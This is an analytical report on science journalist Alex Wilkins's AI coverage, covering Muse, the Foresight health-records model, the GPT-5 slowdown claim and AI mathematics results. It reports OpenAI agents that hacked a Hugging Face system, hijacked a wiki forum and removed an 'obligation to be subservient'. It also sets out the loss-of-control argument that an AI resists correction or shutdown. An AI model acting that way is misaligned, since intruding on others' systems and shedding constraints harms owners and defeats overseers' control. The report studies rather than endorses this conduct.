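# Alex Wilkins's reporting on AI for New Scientist: how he treats claims, experts and risk

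## Wilkins's role and his treatment of new claims in early 2025

Alex Wilkins is a news reporter at New Scientist, a weekly science magazine, where he covers physics, space and artificial intelligence. He has a physics degree from King's College London and a master's in digital journalism from Goldsmiths, according to his profile on Live Forever Club, a membership website. The profile also lists a bimonthly column on AI research, regular appearances on the podcast New Scientist Weekly, interviews with scientists for the podcast Intelligence Squared, and work as a host at live events. Kirker Holidays, a travel company for which he lectures on tours, says he has more than six years' experience in science and technology journalism.

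Much of his AI coverage concerns capability claims, which are statements that an AI system can do a given task, or do it better than earlier systems or people. The evidence here for how he handles them comes from his public posts on the social network Bluesky, published descriptions of podcasts he appeared on, the research he covered, and published replies. It does not include the text of his New Scientist articles, which may well contain experts, qualifications and developers' answers that a two-sentence post leaves out, so it cannot show how often he does anything across his reporting. It also starts only in February 2025. Podcast descriptions from 2023 and 2024 may exist and would help show how he talked about AI in the first years after ChatGPT, but they are not used here.

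Wilkins's own words are the best evidence of his views, though his posts are partly advertisements for articles. Headlines are weaker evidence, since magazine editors commonly write or change them. In a May 2025 post, Wilkins (2025) called the training of a medical AI model "a massive legal and ethical grey area", but the headline on the linked article, "Concerns raised over AI trained on 57 million NHS medical records", attributed the worry to other people. When a reporter quotes an expert, the quotation is evidence of what the expert thinks and that the reporter found it relevant, but not that the reporter agrees. Show notes, the published description of a podcast episode, are still weaker evidence of a guest's opinion, because the programme writes them and wants to attract an audience. This caution applies to the podcast on AI's risks and harms that Wilkins joined in May 2025.

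### Microsoft's gameplay model

On 19 February 2025, Microsoft announced Muse, a generative AI model of a video game. That day, Wilkins posted that Muse could produce "full-length, physically accurate gameplay sequences" for *Bleeding Edge*, an online battle game for teams of four. He added, "Could this lead to fully AI-designed games? Probably not anytime soon."

Microsoft's *Introducing Muse* explains that the system is a transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, trained on recorded matches instead of text. Each recording contained the images on a player's screen and the player's controller actions, and the model learned to continue both. The Decoder's *Microsoft's new AI model "Muse" can generate gameplay* reports that the recordings came from 500,000 anonymised game sessions. Microsoft puts the total at more than a billion images and controller actions, or over seven years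 of continuous play.

For the main demonstrations, the researchers gave Muse one second of real play (ten frames) and every controller action a human player had made over the whole sequence. Muse then had to generate the pictures, and if they closely matched the real play, the model had captured how the game behaves. The team watched this ability develop in a smaller version of the model. With 10,000 training updates, the smaller model produced pictures that quickly deteriorated. With 100,000, the pictures stayed stable, but the model could not handle flying, a relatively rare part of the game, until it had been trained for a million updates.

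Microsoft judged the results by three criteria, which it drew from work with game creators:

- Consistency means that generated play respects the game's dynamics, so that characters follow the controller and do not walk through walls.
- Diversity means that the same opening second can lead to many different continuations. The researchers compared the spread of generated sequences with the spread in human play.
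- Persistency means that the model keeps a change a user makes. If someone pastes an extra character into a frame, the character should stay and behave plausibly in what follows.

The published examples ran for up to two minutes at a resolution of 300 by 180 pixels, far below that of an ordinary television. They all came from one game, *Bleeding Edge*. *World and Human Action Models towards gameplay ideation* (Kanervisto, 2025) presents a model trained only on that game.

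That is far from designing a game. People at the studio Ninja Theory had already invented the characters, maps and rules, and Muse learned to reproduce them. In the consistency tests, a human's recorded button presses steered the action throughout. The persistency tests come closer to design, but a person still makes the creative change and the model keeps it in the gameplay it generates. So "probably not" fits the evidence about this tool. It is less informative about AI and games in general, because an AI system could also make a game by writing its code, and the Muse results provide no evidence about that.

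The post's wording is loose in the part that has no caveats. "Full-length" is a generous description of two-minute clips, and "physically accurate" is stronger than Microsoft's own criterion, which requires only that the play generally reflect the game's physics.

Microsoft said Muse could help people try out ideas, but had not promised fully AI-designed games. In a prototype called the WHAM Demonstrator, a designer loads an image, asks for several continuations and steers one of them with a controller. Microsoft also released the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that other researchers could test it. On Xbox Wire, its games news site, the company said it hoped such models could make older games playable on new devices. The research demonstrations, which all came from a game released in 2020, did not test that.

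Writing on the same day for the trade site Game Developer, Kerr (2025) challenged the claim Microsoft had actually made, complaining in *Microsoft hypes another generative AI model* that the company didn't really explain how the model would help developers. This criticism is harder to answer than Wilkins's. He had rejected a bigger claim that readers might have inferred, which is useful to them but does Microsoft little harm. Microsoft's undated page *About Muse* still labels the model experimental.

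### Foresight and English health records

The second post, on 7 May 2025, was sharper. Researchers at University College London and King's College London had announced a pilot of Foresight, an AI model trained on the records of most people in England. Wilkins wrote that training on such data was a grey area "but researchers have done it anyway". He added that the model "*might*" (his emphasis) one day help doctors predict disease, but that it was "unclear whether it ever can without breaking the law".

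Foresight models medical histories with the method used by large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language. *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues, describes turning each patient's coded record into a sequence of tokens, which stand for events such as diagnoses, operations or medicines. From a patient's events so far, x₁ to xₜ₋₁, the model estimates P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability that each of about 40,000 possible events comes next. Adding a predicted event to the history and predicting again extends the timeline into a possible future. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reports that the project used Llama 2, an open language model from Meta.

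Sources differ on the size of the dataset. Ellershaw and colleagues give 51 million patients and 13 billion events. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives about 57 million people and over 10 billion events, recorded between November 2018 and December 2023.

Most of the published evidence that the approach works came from an earlier model, the original Foresight. *Foresight* (2022) describes how that model drew on hospital records, including the free text of doctors' notes, and how five clinicians tested it by simulating patients and outcomes. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre involved in the work, says the trial took place within two NHS trusts. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025), a paper on a similar model, says the original Foresight showed that it was feasible for one large model to handle many prediction tasks across institutions.

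The national version had far more patients but less detailed records. Richard Dobson, one of its lead researchers, called the data "broad but shallow" in King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025), and hoped to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans later. Results from the hospital model therefore do not automatically apply to the national one. NHS England says that predictions "are validated against real-world data" but gives no scores.

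The privacy campaign group medConfidential makes a stronger charge in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026). It says that a preprint the team posted in August 2026 contains no outputs from the national model, because the researchers had not asked for any to be checked and released before the project stopped. This is an opponent's account, but if it is right, the officials who spoke of a "healthcare revolution" in LBC's *AI model being trained with NHS data from 57m people* (2025) had no released results from the national model to support them.

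Some evidence also supports the possibility Wilkins raised with "might". Moran (2025), in *New AI model simultaneously predicts risk of getting 1,000 diseases*, describes a model built on similar principles from the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research database. It forecasts the risk and timing of more than 1,000 diseases up to a decade ahead. By September 2025, then, the general method looked promising on data from people who had volunteered for research.

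General practitioners (family doctors) had supplied patient data for work on Covid-19, and Foresight was limited to Covid-19 research at launch, as Digital Health's *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* (2025) reported. NHS England listed wider uses as a future aim, but the broad preventive care that made Foresight newsworthy would need permission for uses beyond the pandemic. ICT&health, a Dutch trade magazine, reported that the researchers thought they could rely on exceptions to data protection policy made during the pandemic, and that the legal position of such models was unclear.

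medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator, argues that the records were not anonymous. According to the complaint, the NHS replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with a pseudonym and left everything else unchanged. A woman who has given birth three times would almost certainly have a unique set of maternity dates, and anyone who recognised them could read the rest of her linked history. The regulator's guidance treats pseudonymised records as personal data, so data protection law applies. The training could still be lawful, but somebody has to show a valid legal basis for it.

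The parties also disagree about how the project was approved. NHS England says the researchers gained access after "rigorous approval processes" that involved members of the public. medConfidential says the AI project does not appear in the minutes of the advisory groups that should review uses of GP data, and that the charity Health Data Research UK decided on it through its own board.

GPs' objections carry legal weight here because each practice is the data controller for its patients' records (Ali, 2026, *Data sovereignty and stewardship*). Their joint IT committee, which represents the British Medical Association (the doctors' union) and the Royal College of General Practitioners, wrote to NHS England to question whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. The Royal College's chair said in a statement that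 GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England paused the project in early June, about a month after Wilkins's post, and told Pulse that its data protection officer would review the matter (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

The pause is not a finding that anyone broke the law. medConfidential says the investigation report does not seem to be public. The regulator, the ICO, withheld part of the information when asked for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to its log of the request, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

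The developers have a serious case. The records and the trained model stay inside a secure NHS computing environment that only approved researchers may enter, and the companies supplying the computing power can see neither. Records from nearly everyone also include minority groups and people with rare diseases, whom smaller datasets often miss. A database of 400,000 volunteers is a poor substitute. Unfortunately, the near-complete coverage that gives Foresight its scientific value also makes individual consent so difficult.

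"Grey area" was a fair description on 7 May, and it seemed fairer after the next month's events. Other parts of the post favour the critics too much. "Done it anyway" suggests that the researchers knew their permission was doubtful and went ahead, but they said they had approval. "Ever" is also too strong, because a new legal basis and a full review could in principle make the model usable. However, medConfidential wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet submitted the project for approval.

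### The comparison with K2-18b

Wilkins was at least as cautious about a claim unrelated to AI. In April 2025 astronomers reported possible signs of life on K2-18b, a planet orbiting another star, after seeing hints of a chemical that living things might have produced. Wilkins responded on 17 April that sensational claims of life elsewhere "are just that - claims". He wrote that verifying them would require more work from independent groups, more data and a proper look at non-biological explanations, and could take years, "or forever".

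He followed up on 20 May, reporting that the astronomers had reanalysed their data and found more molecules that could fit it, which made the picture "much, much murkier". By 28 July new observations had found no strong evidence for the apparent biosignature, which supported his caution in April.

Applying the same demands to Muse leads to much the same result as his February post. The data covered one game, and the developers chose the examples and the measures. Outsiders could at least download the weights and check. They can't do this with Foresight because the model sits inside the NHS environment. Privacy requires that restriction, but it means outsiders have to take the developers' word for what Foresight can do.

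Independent comment is a judgement from an expert who neither did the work nor works for the organisation behind it. It is useful because developers, who know their system best, also decide which results the public sees. Peer review does not remove this problem. In March 2025 Wilkins reposted someone else's summary of a dispute over D-Wave, a quantum computing company. D-Wave's claim to have outperformed every classical computer had just passed peer review, but two outside teams said they had matched it using ordinary machines.

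Independent comment also has limits. An outsider who cannot run a model can judge only its description. GPs could speak with authority about the terms on which they shared patient records, but they had no special way of knowing whether Foresight predicts heart attacks. medConfidential is not neutral, although it is independent of the developers.

On this evidence, Wilkins's caution about what AI can do looks like ordinary science reporting. In covering both a video game model and a distant planet, he separated the result from the larger thing people might hope it would lead to. He attaches these warnings to big claims, and posts from the same year about a jacket that thins when its wearer sweats and the best strategy for the board game Guess Who? contain none. If that is his standard, he should also become less cautious when strong results arrive, which can be checked against his later change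 of emphasis on AI in mathematics. The Foresight post differs because most of its doubt concerns permission. More data and independent replication could show that the model predicts disease accurately, but patients and GPs would still have grounds to object to how the researchers got the records.

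## The May 2025 podcast on AI's risks and present harms

Three weeks after his Foresight post, Wilkins was a guest on *The real threat of AI*, a special New Scientist podcast episode about AI as a whole, released on 30 May 2025. Rowan Hooper and Sophie Bushwick hosted it. The other two guests, both from outside the magazine, were Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, and Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Both had new books attacking the AI industry's promises: Becker's *More Everything Forever*, and *The AI Con*, which Bender wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

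The show notes don't attribute opinions to individual speakers, so it is unclear whether Wilkins agreed with the other guests. Becker's and Bender's views are easier to establish because both gave long interviews about their books that year.

### From chatbots to a possible bubble

According to the chapter times in the notes, the rise of chatbots took up about 13 minutes of the podcast, far more than any other subject. The complaint was that chatbots still make glaring mistakes while students use them for homework and other people for wedding speeches.

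Bender thinks chatbots have a more basic problem than the mistakes they make. In her view, a large language model captures which pieces of words go with which others in its training text, and readers supply the meaning. People normally understand language by working out what a speaker is trying to convey, and they do this so automatically that they imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text too. Bender and Hanna call this a parlour trick in *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book.

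Her best example applies even when the chatbot is right. In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, she imagined someone with a medical question. An old-fashioned search might return pages from a hospital, a celebrity doctor and a patients' forum, and the reader can weigh each by its source. A chatbot blends them into one answer, so the reader loses the chance to judge the sources or to meet other patients. Her argument from how the models work is weaker, because a model that learned by predicting words could still turn out to be good at many things, and only tests can show whether it is.

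The episode then turned to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to match people across most intellectual tasks, and to superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Definitions of AGI vary, a point Hanna and Bender (2025) emphasize in *The Myth of AGI*. OpenAI's charter describes it as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender conclude that the vagueness helps companies raise money and avoid accountability.

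Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that AGI is ill-defined and isn't coming. He was more careful with Riley in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!*, where he said it was worth asking what kind of machine could do everything people do. But he objected to naive ideas of intelligence, such as the assumption that a brilliant string theorist would also be good at longevity research.

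AGI's vague definition is a stronger objection to an investment pitch than to a warning, because a system can do damage without meeting anyone's definition.

The podcast covers money and electricity in a little over a minute each. The $500 billion in one chapter title probably refers to Stargate, the AI infrastructure project that Donald Trump announced in January 2025. On energy, Becker mainly criticises Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, for suggesting that AGI will solve climate change. He replies that most of the necessary technology already exists and that the obstacle is political persuasion. He says a superintelligence could get round the need for persuasion only by taking over the world, "and we don't want that".

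Bender and Hanna point to harms that people suffer now, including carbon emissions from data centres and lasting chemical pollution from chip-making. Eye magazine quotes their complaint that people who claim to care about humanity's future should be building the political will to decarbonise, but are instead rushing to build ever-larger models. The complaint is fair to the companies, but not to the campaigners who want to stop them from building such models.

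The notes mention human exploitation as an ethical issue in the AI race. Bender and Hanna describe workers in poorer countries who moderate content, test chatbots for toxic output and remotely drive vehicles that companies advertise as fully automated. In Digital Disruption's *From Dumb to Dangerous*, they also called the idea of a race "ridiculous", because nobody knows where the finish line is and building one AI doesn't stop someone else from building another. Becker calls China a "convenient boogeyman", though he admits he knows little about what Chinese developers believe. Companies may still cut corners if they think they are in a race.

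The next chapter, a short one, covered how companies thrust AI on the public. Defenders of AI tutors and therapists often say these tools are better than nothing. Bender and Hanna ask why the alternative is nothing when so much money is going into AI.

The last chapter was about whether AI is a bubble. Hanna told KQED that technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars while OpenAI took in perhaps $10 billion a year. She and Bender expect a crash but give no date, so their prediction is hard to disprove. A crash also wouldn't show that AI doesn't work. The internet survived the dot-com crash, the comparison used in the notes, even though many investors were ruined.

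### Extinction or erosion

Just before discussing the bubble, the podcast spent about three minutes on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The programme's notes frame the question as whether superintelligent machines will "want to wipe us out when they get smart enough" or whether the real threat is "the slow erosion of truth and democracy", though Wilkins may not share this framing.

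The two outside guests, Bender and Hanna, say that the probability of doom is the wrong thing to ask about when AI already produces fake pornography of real people and helps armies choose targets. Hanna compares synthetic text to a toxic spill that nobody can clean up. They think "doomers" and "boosters" hold the same position, since both believe powerful AI is imminent and inevitable and differ only about how it will end. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes Becker's similar claim that prophets of doom "serve the same interests" as prophets of salvation. According to the podcast Keen On America, Becker would rather people looked at how others use existing systems and what those systems consume.

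But we can't judge whether a belief is true by who gains from it. Becker also told Riley that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is prominent for predicting AI doom, is sincere, which further weakens the argument from motives. The phrase "the same position" also leaves out a large disagreement about policy, since some doomers want to halt the work that boosters want to speed up.

The case for taking loss of control seriously doesn't need machines that hate people. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out roughly as follows:

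1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from an AI system, just as King Midas did when he wished for gold.
2. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running, gain resources and protect the goal from change, because all of these help it succeed.
3. An AI that can improve itself may quickly become far more capable than people.
4. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it or switch it off, it has a reason to resist.
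5. If it is capable enough, they fail.

The third step is the most speculative. Researchers can use much weaker systems to look for the problems in the first, second and fourth steps. Swoboda and colleagues also describe how someone could cause a catastrophe by using AI to help make a biological weapon, even if the AI has no wayward goals.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case most starkly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published later in 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the book's central claim is that life on Earth will end if companies succeed in building AI that is smarter than people at everything. Kraus (2025) was less certain in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. A reviewer for Arc couldn't say with confidence whether the book was right, but thought it unwise to dismiss it.

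None of this requires ignoring present harms. Swoboda and colleagues examined the argument that talk of extinction distracts from these harms by feeding hype, letting executives dominate the debate and turning lawmakers' attention to the distant future. They found little support for it. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom than talk of extinction, and California's governor signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one aimed at catastrophic risk. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

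Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so this was not a neutral source. But an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi supports the same conclusion. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accounts of existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. The experiment doesn't show whether funders and regulators can also attend to both.

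A deeper problem with the choice in the show notes is that erosion may be one way a catastrophe happens. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that smaller disruptions can accumulate and interact, weakening democratic institutions, markets and social trust until society can no longer withstand a shock. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) likewise treats incremental AI development as an existential risk, even without a sudden takeover. Someone who accepts these arguments could worry about truth and democracy *because* of existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, recommend that the two camps work together on shared problems.

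Becker and Bender have both publicly rejected the loss-of-control case, so the episode's outside guests leaned one way. Hooper, Bushwick or Wilkins may have argued the other side, and the notes mention that many researchers are worried. The guest list doesn't show that Wilkins chose the guests or shared their opinions, or that New Scientist's other episodes had the same balance. The magazine may have booked Becker and Bender simply because both had books to promote and Becker had written for it.

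### The 2026 agent incidents

By autumn 2026 there was better evidence on part of this dispute from AI agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by running code, using websites and so on. The best-known case, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, was an OpenAI agent that autonomously hacked a system at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. MacDonald (2026) noted in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that OpenAI had not disclosed this.

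On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one case, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September the company had warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*.

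Four more cases followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them.

These incidents are far less serious than extinction, and they don't give a failure rate without a count of the tasks that agents completed safely. They are relevant to the first and fourth steps of the loss-of-control argument, because agents did things their developer did not want on systems that belonged to other people. The "subservient" case sounds like resistance to control, but that phrase alone can't show whether the agent was protecting a goal or just deleting an instruction that got in its way.

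The delays matter at least as much. Swoboda and colleagues quote Schmidt's 2016 reassurance that if AI began to threaten humanity, people would notice and turn the computers off. He has since called AI an existential risk, mainly because of misuse. A superintelligence trying to kill everyone might be easier to notice than a data breach, or it might be much better at hiding. Either way, it is not encouraging that a leading developer took months over incidents it considered critical.

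The programme's either/or framing has held up badly. An agent that breaks into someone else's system harms the owner now, and the break-in is also a small loss of control. The agent can do this without wanting to wipe anyone out, and the damage has little to do with the slow erosion of truth.

Bender's record is mixed. She objects to language that presents software as the actor and leaves out the people involved, as headlines about agents "going rogue" do. OpenAI's staff built these agents, and the company decided what to tell the public. But she and Hanna also dismissed both AGI and doom as "all fiction" on any time horizon, which is much harder to defend now that agents have taken harmful actions nobody asked for. The hacking also fits poorly with the idea that the technology is a parlour trick with words.

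Sceptics still make Becker's separate prediction that AGI isn't coming. In September 2026, after Anthropic employees said publicly that the AI they were building could kill billions of people, Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can create superintelligence. The agent incidents can't refute him, because they concern how well developers control today's systems, not how capable later ones will be. But he concedes in his title that the attempt can do harm even if it fails.

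## Mathematics and the pace of AI progress from 2025 to 2026

In July 2025, several AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. Wilkins was a guest on a podcast about the result, and according to its show notes, humans were still in the lead "for now".

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each country's team of up to six students faces six problems in algebra, combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth seven points, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google DeepMind's model solved five problems perfectly within the 4.5-hour time limit, scoring 35 out of 42 points. Jackson (2025) reports in *Google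 DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI* that this matched a result from OpenAI.

A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, enough for silver, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages first and the computation took two to three days. The 2025 model worked in ordinary language from start to finish and explored several possible solutions at once before giving an answer. DeepMind had also trained it further on mathematical proofs and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints.

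The contest's coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they use for students and confirmed that they were complete and correct. They did not examine the model or how DeepMind ran it. The proofs are therefore strong evidence, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account of the conditions.

Every Olympiad problem has already been solved, and its setters know that a talented teenager can solve it in a few hours. Mathematicians working on an open research question have no such assurance, since the conjecture may be false or its proof may need ideas nobody has had yet. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* makes the same distinction, but adds that the Olympiad results persuaded mathematicians to try the models on their own work.

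Some students solved all six problems, so "in the lead" was correct. The "for now" began to matter in research within months. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT on a question from 1983 about Yurii Nesterov's fast method for finding the lowest point of a function. Nobody had been able to prove that the method always settled there instead of overshooting back and forth forever. ChatGPT repeatedly gave Ryu wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He fed the correct parts back and had a proof of a simpler case after about 12 hours' work. The full proof took a few more days. The model supplied many of the ideas, but a human expert still had to catch every error.

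### The GPT-5 headline

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and New Scientist ran an article headlined "GPT-5's modest gains suggest AI progress is slowing down". *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, a critical article in the newsletter Obsolete, names Wilkins as the writer of the New Scientist piece. It quotes him as saying that GPT-5 had improved on GPT-4, but that on many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI systems) the gain was smaller than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

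Wilkins told Obsolete that it was hard to compare models released years apart, because many of the old tests had fallen out of use. He said that on MMLU, a broad knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. On HumanEval, a programming test, the three models scored 0%, 67% and 93.4%.

His sentence is accurate for both tests, but the tests are poor evidence for the headline. GPT-4 had gained 42 points on MMLU, leaving only 14 to gain, so no later model could improve as much, a problem researchers call saturation. On HumanEval, GPT-5's improvement is the larger one when measured by the proportional drop in failures instead of the rise in successes. GPT-4 cut the failure rate from 100% to 33%, a factor of three, and GPT-5 cut it from 33% to 6.6%, a factor of five.

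Epoch AI, a research group, tried to avoid saturation by using different tests for each period. It chose benchmarks that people often cited at the time and that the older model struggled with, and it found dramatic gains for both GPT-4 and GPT-5. This method tends to favour large gains, and Epoch AI admits that such comparisons are subjective.

A better measure for long comparisons comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of programming task, measured by how long the task takes a person, that a model completes half the time. The measure has no maximum score. Obsolete gives METR's estimates, from which the size of each step follows:

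| Step | Change in time horizon | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 9 seconds to 5 minutes | 33 times |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 36 seconds to 5 minutes | 8 times |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 5 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 times |

GPT-5's step was slightly smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the public first encountered ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, and GPT-5's step was more than three times as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that astonished people in 2023.

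The releases were also unevenly spaced. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, so 33-fold growth meant doubling about every 6.7 months. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so 27-fold growth meant doubling about every 6.1 months. These estimates are too rough to prove that progress sped up, but they show no slowdown. Epoch AI's estimates of 36-fold and 25-fold growth lead to the same conclusion.

GPT-5 disappointed people partly because they compared it with models only a few months old. OpenAI's o4-mini had already scored 99% on HumanEval, so GPT-5 looks slightly worse by comparison.

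Wilkins could have made a better case for caution. Obsolete itself mentions a METR experiment suggesting that AI tools can slow programmers down while seeming to help, and another finding that AI code that passes automated tests often needs much more work. High scores may therefore exaggerate how useful a model is. The newsletter also acknowledges that GPT-3's successors learned to follow instructions without being shown examples, an advance that later models could not repeat.

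The headline was weakest in mathematics, where progress was fast but hard for most users to notice. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 9.3% on one set of difficult problems. OpenAI reported nearly 97% for GPT-5 Pro.

### The March 2026 episode

Seven months after the GPT-5 article, Wilkins joined Rowan Hooper for New Scientist's *Mathematics is Undergoing the Biggest Change in its History* (2026), a podcast episode released on 13 March. The show notes, which are promotional, briefly quote him as calling the subject "one of the most remarkable stories" he had ever worked on. This contrasts sharply with the "probably not anytime soon" in his post on video games a year earlier.

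Some mathematicians were equally impressed. In February, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their models attempt ten research-level questions. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. With varying amounts of human help, the models solved more than half. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote afterwards that the technology was very likely "bigger than the computer", Quanta Magazine reported.

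The show notes went further than the evidence when they said AI was "starting to solve mathematical theorems better than humans". Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, was still describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", and a success rate means little if it leaves out those failures.

The notes gave the Erdős problems as an example of AI's progress. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of questions, many of them easy to state. One asks whether, for every whole number n greater than 1, there are positive whole numbers a, b and c such that 4/n = 1/a + 1/b + 1/c. Some of the problems resisted serious attempts for decades, while others stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. A language model may also find an answer that someone published long ago in an obscure journal. So when someone claims to have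 solved an Erdős problem, others need to check that the proof is both correct and new.

Formal proof deals with the first. A formal proof is written so that a computer program can check every step, and two chapters of the episode were about it. The most widely used program is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

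A simple example is the proof that two even numbers add up to an even number. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. Given two even numbers, k + k and m + m, the proof must supply a whole number that gives their sum when added to itself. If a model supplies k + m, Lean checks that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m) and accepts the step. If it supplies k − m, or cites a theorem that doesn't exist, the check fails, however confident the model's explanation sounds.

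That makes hallucination much less dangerous in mathematics than in medicine or law. A model can guess thousands of times, and only the guesses that pass verification count. In *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe an agent built this way. A language model proposes strategies and Lean verifies the steps, which Ryu had done by hand. The agent solved nine open Erdős problems.

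Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. If someone writes a definition wrongly, the program will still certify a proof, but of a different theorem. For this reason, Yates (2026) argues in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that formal proofs still need human scrutiny.

The episode also discussed the future of mathematicians. According to the notes, their work faced an "existential threat", which referred to their profession, not to human extinction. One professor said, "We are running out of places to hide." None of the people Quanta Magazine interviewed early in 2026 thought that AI would replace mathematicians, although Tao expected the field's institutions and culture to change greatly. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study worried that mathematicians would lose their direct experience of understanding. Ryu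 had taken leave from his university to work for OpenAI.

### From Erdős to Riemann

Wilkins's next named appearance in the episode list for New Scientist's *The World, the Universe and Us* was on 27 March 2026, when he discussed a truck carrying antimatter around CERN. Joshua Howgego presented a June episode on DeepMind's simulated worlds. No later AI episode naming Wilkins has been found, so it is unclear what he thought of later results, which were much bigger than those available in March.

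In May an OpenAI model helped disprove an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős, as OpenAI describes in *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*. Scepticism about AI's mathematical ability was still respectable. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes Tao comparing earlier AI work to "a really clever student who has memorized everything for the test" but lacks deep understanding.

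The problem in that headline is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with a small part of the fluid moving infinitely fast. On 8 September OpenAI announced that a smooth flow can blow up. Smithsonian Magazine describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem together, probably costing millions of dollars, and OpenAI checked the result in Lean.

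A dispute over credit began at once. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Their work built on a programme that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Verifying a theorem with a formal proof does not establish whose ideas it depends on.

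The Riemann hypothesis fell next. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable values of s is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. Some of its zeros are easy to find, at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the others have a real part of exactly ½. Their positions determine how far the primes stray from their average spacing, so much of number theory depends on whether he was right.

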